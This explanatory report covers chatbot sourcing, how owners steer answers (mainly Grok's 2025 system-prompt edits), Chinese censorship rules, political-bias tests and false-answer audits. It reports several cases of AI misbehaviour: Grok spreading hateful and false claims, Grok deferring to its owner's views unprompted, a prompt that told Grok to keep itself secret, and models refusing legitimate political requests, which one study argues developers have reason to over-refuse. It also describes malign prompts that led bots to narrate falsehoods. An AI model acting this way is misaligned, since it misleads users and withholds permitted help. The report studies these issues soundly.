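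The effect on training may also grow with time. Blocking a crawler today doesn't delete the pages it copied last year, and most developers' collections go back further than the blocks do. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers deleted a site's text from every past crawl if the site had blocked any of the AI crawlers on their list. English lost more text than other languages.

When a chatbot searches the web live, blocking it from a site can affect its answers immediately. Before the 2026 midterm elections, two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign discovered that Ballotpedia, a long-established election reference site with a team of about 90, was blocking ChatGPT. Ballotpedia's chief executive told the Washington Post that faulty security settings caused the block. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force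 in America's election information machine*, report that ChatGPT was meanwhile citing the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers to election questions. One man runs that site, and AI agents compile its candidate profiles.

The Post's other results make it doubtful that the block caused ChatGPT to use the weaker site. Microsoft's Copilot cited the Ballot Brief in 75% of its answers, even though the reported block affected ChatGPT. ChatGPT's rate fell to 4% in a second round of tests, but by then the Post had shown OpenAI its results and Ballotpedia had removed the block at about the same time, so either could explain the drop. Claude moved in the opposite direction, from established non-profit guides towards frequent links to the Ballot Brief.

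### Why publishers block, and why few leave Google

Publishers' main complaint is that chatbots use their work without sending readers to their sites. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. In their own study, at least half of the pages that Overviews cited carried display advertising, which earns money only if people visit. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Blocking chatbots also helps publishers sell access to their articles, because developers have less reason to pay for what they can copy for free.

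Publishers that block chatbots can also lose visitors if the chatbots stop linking to them. This may be why so few have left AI Overviews. Google opened a separate opt-out setting at the end of August 2026, after Britain's competition regulator adopted a right to opt out. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) examined 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, since these had the clearest record of objecting. A week after the setting opened, Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of them, though a week is a short time for a publisher to make a commercial decision.

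Developers rely on open pages because the public web is cheap and enormous, and because chatbots need current sources to answer questions about recent events. Licences cover only the publishers that sign them. If the best-funded newsrooms refuse access without payment, the remaining sources include public agencies and Wikipedia, but also state broadcasters that charge nothing and the Pravda network, which helps crawlers find its pages. Xu and colleagues worry that the same problem could also develop more slowly, as lost advertising leaves less original reporting for chatbots to cite.

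### Which pages AI Overviews choose

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. On average, 29.8% of the domains an Overview cited were not on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The Overviews therefore do more than summarise that page, though Google describes them as backed by "top web results". The other sources could still come from Google's ranking, for instance from the second page of results or from related searches run in the background.

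The researchers also scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Whether the Overviews' sources came out ahead depended on how far down the page the comparison went:

| Search results compared | Overview sources | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
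| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Overview sources look much better than the first page of results as a whole because half of all first-page links went to social media, video and forum sites, compared with 14% of Overview citations. For someone who reads only the top few results, Overview sources are no improvement. About half the searches concerned sports, and many sites have no credibility score, so the averages don't describe every kind of question equally well.

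The choice of source matters more in health. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 medical questions to Google in September 2026 and received an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results, although those with citations listed an average of 8.5 sources. Commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline featured more heavily in the Overviews, while academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service did better in ordinary search.

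The ordinary results also scored slightly higher on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether a page identifies a qualified author or reviewer and discloses its funding. Agnoli and colleagues contrast this with Xu and colleagues' more favourable result, but Xu and colleagues also found a slight advantage for ordinary search when they compared only the top five.

Better citations might not produce better answers. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between accuracy and how well the cited pages supported the text. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. The model that writes the Overviews may draw largely on its training, or it may compose an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of Overview claims were unsupported by their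 sources, and saw little connection between that problem and the quality of the sources.

Chatbots and AI summaries don't seem to favour state media more than search engines do. In its August 2026 test with NewsGuard, NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them.

### Who supplies answers about candidates

Small sites can become major sources when chatbots answer election questions. The Post asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide to an address in each of about 3,100 American counties. Besides the Ballot Brief, they regularly cited two other new sites that depend on AI to gather and summarise information, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote. Few established publishers produce a page on every candidate in the country, but software can do so cheaply, and these pages closely match voters' questions.

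The Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. The site also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one person. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, had been open about wanting chatbots to read the site, and he changed how it works after the Post showed him its findings. AI-written sources are also common outside elections. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment.

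Other sites promote a political candidate. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet but had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten sites that each back one Democrat in a competitive House race. Nobody has established who runs them, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement.

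Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so a chatbot's developer can limit their influence through its choice of search results. Openly partisan pages are harder to rule out. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots' political answers mostly cited news coverage, but the strongest individual references were explainers, some from news outlets and some from party platforms and campaign websites. A candidate's own site is a good source for what the candidate promises, but it becomes misleading when a chatbot uses it to judge which candidate has the best plan, since a campaign that publishes more will tend to look better.

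### Does licensed news prevent false answers?

In February 2026, NewsGuard tested three voice chatbots. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report in *Risky AI* that ChatGPT Voice produced false claims 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ produced none. Amazon attributes Alexa+'s result to its partnerships with news organisations, including Reuters, the Associated Press, the New York Times and more than 200 local newspapers, and to what it calls comprehensive guardrails.

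The 45% and 50% figures come only from prompts that asked the bot to narrate a false story as if it were true, for example as a radio segment. NewsGuard tested each bot on 20 false claims, presenting each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question and this "malign" request. Over all 60 prompts, Gemini repeated a falsehood 14 times (23%) and ChatGPT 13 times (22%). The write-up swaps the two bots' malign-prompt figures in one passage, but with 20 such prompts per bot, the difference is one answer. On the neutral and leading questions, which are closer to what most users ask, each bot failed between three and five times out of 40.

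This makes licensed news a weak explanation for most of the gap. A bot can write a script for a false story or refuse to, whether or not it has accurate information about the story. Its response to a malign request depends mainly on whether the developer has trained or instructed it to decline. ChatGPT repeated none of the health falsehoods but a third of the foreign disinformation, which also suggests that its safeguards vary by subject. NewsGuard counted a refusal as a pass, so Alexa+ didn't need accurate news to score perfectly, although it often explained why a claim was false.

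Access to reporting could well have helped Alexa+ with the neutral and leading questions. But OpenAI has news partners too, including the Washington Post, and its bot still failed. Blachez and colleagues claim in a subheading that access to accurate news can prevent false claims, but they concede in the text that the companies' secrecy makes the differences hard to explain. Settling the matter would require testing Alexa+ with its licensed news switched off and everything else unchanged.

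OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply reliable voting information, but Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found that these did not prevent significant errors. For example, ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. A licence gives the chatbot accurate material, but the system still has to select it over an open page that matches the question better.

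Chatbots don't always name their sources, so citation counts are a poor guide to how much licensed material they use. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an analysis in which ChatGPT was the worst of the four at crediting the news outlets it used.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Wikipedia is especially useful to developers because it is free and covers almost every subject. Its English edition was the second most cited site in Xu and colleagues' study, after YouTube, with 4.4% of all Overview citations. Volunteers decide what it contains, and on contested subjects they argue over wording and sources on public discussion pages. A chatbot that fetches an article during a dispute gets the version posted at that moment, usually without the editors' discussion. Some editors have also added citations to Pravda sites, so propaganda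 can reach chatbots through a more reputable source.

Those volunteers generally start out as readers, and Wikipedia may be losing some readers to AI answers that draw on its articles. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI Overviews reduce traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's Grok model, not volunteers, writes the articles, and xAI also writes Grok's instructions, so one company controls both the model and the rules it follows. Other companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, have cited Grokipedia. Their users see a link to an encyclopedia, and only those who know what Grokipedia is will realise that the chatbot is relying on another language model.

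## How developers and owners steer answers

Publishers and search companies influence what a chatbot can read, but its developer decides how it responds to that material. Developers use the same few tools to make a chatbot polite, to stop it from helping with crimes and, sometimes, to protect its owner or favour one side in politics.

### What a developer can change after pretraining

| Tool | When a change takes effect | What outsiders can see |
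|---|---|---|
| Post-training examples | With the next version of the model, often weeks or months later | Very little |
| Guidelines for people who rate answers | With the next version of the model | Nothing, unless documents leak |
| System prompt | From the next conversation | The text, if the developer publishes all of it |
| Source lists for search | From the next search | The cited pages, but rarely the list |
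| Output filters | From the next answer | A refusal or a missing answer, without the reason |

Raters' guidelines can have a large effect because raters apply them to thousands of answers. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, internal documents reviewed by Business Insider show that xAI advised the people who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology" and to avoid "social phobias" such as racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. In June 2025, Elon Musk also asked users of his social network, X, for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Outsiders can't tell which replies, if any, xAI used.

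Output filters and post-training can produce identical refusals, but a filter runs on the developer's own servers and stays there when someone downloads the model. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that restrictions learned in training stay in the model wherever it is used, including in products that foreign companies build on it.

Developers can also alter a model's internal workings directly. In 2024, Anthropic found the part of Claude's internal activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The resulting chatbot recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and put the bridge into love stories. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains that this kind of change takes much more work than editing a system prompt. A subtler change would be very hard to spot.

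### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner's company changing a chatbot's political answers, partly because it made its mistakes in public. Anyone on X can tag it in a post and get a public reply.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction removed one kind of evidence before Grok wrote its answer, without requiring Grok to write anything false.

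Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company removed it once users complained (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin said the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also told Grok never to display the prompt itself, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against it appearing in answers by accident. Outsiders could establish what the instruction was, but not who had approved it.

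On 14 May, Grok began to bring "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Someone who asked about a baseball pitcher's salary got a reply about attacks on white farmers. There is no evidence of an organised campaign to kill white farmers, but Musk had repeatedly promoted the idea. Some replies called the claim "highly debated" but also mentioned that South African courts had rejected it.

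xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It didn't name the person or release the text. Grok offered users a supposed copy of the instruction, but chatbots can invent such things. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that a prompt change was the likely cause, since it is the quickest way to alter answers without checking what else it affects. xAI also attributed a later reply, in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, to the same change. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to require review of any changes and to monitor answers around the clock.

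The pitcher's salary gave this one away. The same instruction limited to questions about South Africa could have lasted much longer.

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and he promised to fix it. xAI made the next change officially over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI says that such an edit can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour without a full update. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to extremism and called itself "MechaHitler".

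xAI attributed Grok's hateful posts to old instructions, not to the new "politically incorrect" line that many people blamed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length. xAI said a code update late on 7 July had brought back the old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. They included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In a hateful thread, xAI said, these lines led Grok to continue the hatred instead of refusing. The company said it had identified them by testing parts of the instructions separately.

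That explanation fits posts in which users had clearly baited the chatbot. xAI also restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers a week later, so it evidently didn't consider that line the main cause. But Simon Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people doesn't appear anywhere in the published history of Grok's prompts. Less than two months after xAI promised to publish those prompts, the public file left out an instruction that xAI itself blamed for the posts.

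### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

A chatbot can defer to its owner's views without being instructed to, as Grok 4 did after its release on 9 July 2025. When Willison asked Grok for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and used them to choose its answer. Other users saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but Grok didn't look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

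The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok's published prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok used Musk's views as a guide without being told to, because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. The wording of the question also mattered. "Who should one support?" produced a longer answer from a wider range of sources than "Who do you support?"

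xAI's explanation was almost the same as Willison's. It said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so looked for the company's or Musk's. It added a line requiring independent analysis instead, and Willison linked to the public record of the edit. Of the four incidents, this is the one outsiders could check most thoroughly, because they could see the searches, repeat them and read the correction. They still couldn't see what in Grok's training had encouraged the habit, and xAI said it was also working on a fix to the model itself.

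### How much a prompt can change

The New York Times later measured the effect of these edits. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under successive versions of its system prompt. They used Grok's API, which lets programmers use the model in their own software. This method largely separates the effect of the prompt from that of further training.

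The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics, but named the left under the 6 July prompt. Its answers still leaned left on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A business version, which ran without these instructions, gave answers closer to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

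A system prompt can quickly change what a model emphasises, but it has to work against everything the model learned in training. Musk ran into this limit with Grok. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix it through its system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

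Newer versions of Grok still give political answers that depend heavily on the setting. On 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, with web search on. The question demanded one name and told the models not to hedge. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
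| Answers requested | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those for the favoured party | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |

Those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. GPT recommended Democrats in 75% of all its answers, and Grok recommended Republicans in 66% of all its answers. In a follow-up with search off and the candidates' names and parties supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed both conditions at once, the comparison can't separate the effect of turning search off from the effect of supplying the names and parties.

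The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so most users won't see these recommendations. People may still see them in products that other companies build on the API. Convovo didn't write a system prompt for Grok, but each request contained about 1,240 extra input tokens that the researchers couldn't read or remove.

### Published prompts as a check

Publishing prompts has helped because users can compare versions, reporters can rerun old ones, and a company that promises a correction has to show it. But in May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major developers whose prompts were public, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

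A published prompt is weak evidence that nothing else is influencing the answers. The file may be incomplete or out of date, as Grok's was in July 2025. Willison proposed that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, since its manual process had failed. This would prevent forgotten updates, but outsiders would still have to trust the company to release everything. They also wouldn't see the raters' guidelines, the output filters or habits acquired in training, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk.

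Published prompts are more useful as a check when outsiders also test the chatbot repeatedly. If the answers change while the published prompt stays the same, either the developer has changed something else or the search results have changed. Outsiders may need the company's help to find out which.

### China's content rules

In China, the government decides which political subjects developers must restrict, and the developers choose how. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Before launch, companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps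 had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The regulator also makes companies change how their systems work. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cites the regulator's own account of a 2025 campaign. According to that account, the AI company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for collecting web pages, while other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content. The government's demands can therefore affect both the text a model learns from and the answers that reach the user.

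Pan and Xu measured the result by asking four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases in short replies. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested.

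| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–2.8% |

Refusal rates alone don't show which model misleads users most. BaiChuan refused most often, but only about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models and about 22% for DeepSeek. Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice when an answer about internet censorship leaves out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

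Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than regulation. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American developers was much larger. Chinese training text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, since answers would then depend mainly on the language of the question. The gap between developers mostly disappeared on 30 less sensitive subjects, where the Chinese models should also have refused far more often if they were simply less capable or more cautious. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, though a single model can't establish a trend. The researchers say their evidence fits government-mandated censorship but doesn't prove that the rules caused the difference.

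Liu and colleagues gave ten models requests involving the same political activity, changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same in each setting.

The models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate criticism but suppress posts that could bring crowds together, since even a rally in support of the government shows people how to organise one.

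The models were less selective than that comparison suggests, because they also refused some criticism that didn't involve organising. Liu and colleagues argue that developers have good reason to refuse too much, because the government learns from the complaints it tolerates, whereas a company that lets a forbidden answer through gains nothing and runs a legal risk. In Chinese, the models deflected questions more often than they refused them outright. The models that refused most were not the hardest to get around by rewording the request.

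This kind of censorship is harder for users to document than deleted posts. Other people may have saved a post before it disappeared, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. The censorship also isn't confined to Chinese companies. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board reports that a test done for it on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI found more refusals to criticise governments with restrictive speech laws. No Chinese regulator makes an American company refuse a request sent from Australia, so the company's own safety training is a more likely cause.

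### The American neutrality order

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for them. A company can meet part of the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

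The order doesn't bind chatbots sold to the public and, unlike China's rules, doesn't require approval before launch. But developers may not want to maintain separate models for the government and the public, so a purchasing rule could still influence both. Democrats feared that the order would push chatbots to the right. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

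The main chatbots showed little sign of having shifted politically by the summer of 2026. In a Washington Post test reported by Schaul (2026) in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, most models still favoured left-leaning arguments. An earlier set of political quizzes, described in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, also showed no significant change in response to Washington politics, except in Grok. Neither result shows whether versions sold to agencies behave differently.

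### Disclosure or better evidence?

One response is to treat developers like newspaper editors, since a rule that tells a chatbot to trust or distrust the media is an editorial choice. On this view, no list of sources is neutral, and users should at least be able to see who made the choices. The writer Max Read, quoted in Platformer, argues that an AI its owners can control deserves the same suspicion as any newspaper or cable channel. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that companies should be clearer about their values so that people know what they are using.

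The other response is that some choices are better than others because the evidence supports them. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to present significant viewpoints fairly but to give each one attention in proportion to its support. A chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines had killed millions would be balanced but badly wrong, even if the rule that produced its answer were disclosed.

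The two positions can be combined by treating questions of fact and questions of value differently. Evidence can settle whether Ukraine bombed a monastery, and a developer can defend its choice of sources by showing that they have been accurate. But people who agree on every economic forecast may still want different things, so evidence can't settle how high taxes should be. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher, similarly told Schaul that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. For those questions, presenting the main arguments is a reasonable default, though some scholars object that a middle position tends to help whoever is already stronger.

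Disclosure is useful in both cases because the company decides which questions evidence has settled. In its July 2025 prompt, xAI also asked Grok to substantiate its claims. Critics objected to the sources xAI told Grok to distrust, and they could do so only because xAI had published the instruction.

### Why measures of political slant disagree

Checking whether a model follows a neutrality rule requires a test, but the available tests can disagree sharply about the same model. The Washington Post asked each model to answer about 30 political questions in no more than 30 words each, and a reporter marked whether each answer made left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Vetto, an AI evaluation company, had a simulated user talk to each model for 26 to 30 messages in 54 scenarios. Four other models then judged whether the tested model had stayed neutral.

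| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post) | Passed as neutral (Vetto) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the Post's figures for each model. Gemini came first in one test and last in the other. A model can give balanced short answers and still drift towards a persistent user's opinions over a long conversation. The 30-word limit leaves little room to present a second side, as Anthropic complained. Vetto warns that the judges may have political biases of their own.

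Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, one worded from the left and one from the right, and checks whether the model treats both equally well. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* gives scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models and 89% for GPT-5. A model could score well by arguing enthusiastically for either side on request, even if it took the left-leaning position whenever a question had no slant. Anthropic acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

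Political quizzes are easier to score, but their results depend heavily on how researchers give them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, which places people on left–right and authoritarian–libertarian scales. It sampled 300 combinations of settings such as language, wording and the order of the options. Most models scored libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly influenced each model's score. The result of a single run could therefore partly reflect the test setup.

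Other researchers compare models with real politicians. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on proposals that parliaments had already decided, then compared the models' votes with each party's. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) examined 66 models using Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with politicians, and found that the models' apparent politics depended on how they were tested. As the title indicates, models that looked progressive on general questions were closer to the centre on concrete votes.

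Even the formula for agreement can affect the result. One version used in that research is:

agreement = 100 × (1 − |a − b|/100)

Here a and b are the model's and a politician's answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If the model's answer is 75 and the politician's is 25, agreement on that question is 50. The main analysis used squared differences instead, so a gap of 100 counted as much as four gaps of 50, rather than two. Squaring slightly favours centrist parties, whose moderate answers are rarely far from anyone's. Changing the formula moved agreement by 3 to 8 percentage points but did not change the overall left-to-right pattern.

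Scoring answers as left or right also counts every departure from the middle as bias, regardless of the facts. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's questions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Gemini's score was balanced partly because it was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory. Asking the public doesn't solve this problem, but it does show what people want. In a study by researchers from Dartmouth and Stanford, 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' answers and preferred neutral ones even to those that matched their own party.

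Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by comparing the same model's answers under different conditions, which doesn't require defining a perfectly neutral answer. The New York Times found this way that a new prompt had moved Grok to the right, and Liu and colleagues found that the word "China" made a refusal more likely.

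## How often chatbots give false answers, and what the audits measure

Researchers audit chatbots by asking them a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. Published error rates range from about 10% to nearly 50%, largely because auditors ask different questions and count different things as errors. A chatbot with a 45% error rate in one audit may be at least as accurate as one with an 11% error rate in another.

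### The main audits

NewsGuard's False Claims Monitor began as a monthly audit and is now quarterly. Its analysts choose false claims that are spreading in the news and put them to ten or eleven chatbots, using the same neutral, leading and malign wordings as its test of voice bots. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28%. The public page for the May round, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no percentage, and readers must fill in a form to get the full report.

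The EBU and the BBC tested chatbots on ordinary news questions rather than known falsehoods. They chose 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated the answers on criteria such as accuracy, sourcing and context. The broadcasters collected about 3,000 answers, including some to local questions, and based their main results on the 2,709 rated answers to the 30 shared questions.

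Several groups tested election information before the 2026 American midterms. For the largest project, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to collect more than 150,000 answers about close races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Schaul and Duncan's analysis of The Washington Post's voter guides tested whether chatbots could match an address to the right races.

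The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims it was investigating, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. This is a count rather than a rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the other results.

| Audit | When | Questions | What counts as a failure | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | False claims in the news, in neutral, leading and malign wording | Repeating the claim | Answer | 35% |
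| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 30 news questions from audiences | Any significant issue | Answer | 45% (sourcing 31%, accuracy 20%) |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending Google searches | No clear support in the cited pages | Single claim | 11% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Voting questions from Google's autocomplete | Outdated or inaccurate fact | Answer | 13.9% (5.9% could mislead a voter) |
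| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | Requests for a voter guide to an address | Wrong congressional district | Guide that named a district | 22% (48% of all guides named none) |
| Full Fact | Five months, published August 2026 | Fake content and false claims online | Major error | Error | 39 errors |

### How each audit would score the same answer

Suppose a voter asks how to take part in the next election, and a chatbot replies with ten factual statements. One gives the registration deadline as 20 October, but the official page it cites lists 13 October. Another correctly gives the poll closing time as 8 p.m., but it has no citation, and none of the sources cited elsewhere in the reply mentions closing times. The other eight are correct and properly sourced.

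| Audit | Wrong date | Missing citation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Matters only if it is the false claim being tested | No effect | Usually a pass |
| EBU and BBC | Probably a significant accuracy issue | A sourcing issue, perhaps a significant one | One failed answer |
| Xu and colleagues | One unsupported claim | One unsupported claim | Two failures in ten claims |
| Gardner | Inaccurate, and could mislead a voter | No effect on the accuracy rates | One failed answer |
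| Schaul and Duncan | No effect on the district score | No effect | Depends on the district |
| Full Fact | One error, if judged major | Probably no effect | At most one error |

The same answer therefore has an error rate of 100% by the broadcasters' method, 20% by Xu and colleagues' and, in most cases, zero by NewsGuard's. If NewsGuard were testing a rumour about voting machines, the answer would pass as long as it rejected the rumour, even though it gave the wrong deadline.

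Small changes to the example would affect some scores and not others. If the chatbot had copied 20 October from an out-of-date page, Xu and colleagues would count the date as supported, because they check answers only against the cited pages, even though the voter would be just as badly informed. If the chatbot had given a deadline that was too early, the answer would still be inaccurate but less likely to make anyone miss the real deadline.

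### Refusals and missing answers

NewsGuard's best-known finding is that chatbots' false answers nearly doubled in a year, but the chatbots also answered more of the prompts. They declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, according to a NewsGuard summary reprinted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025).

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
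| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Both false answers and correct ones became more common, because the chatbots began to answer questions they had previously refused. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%, much less than a doubling. NewsGuard's monthly reports also used a broader "fail rate" that counted refusals as failures, and this rate fell from 49% to 35%.

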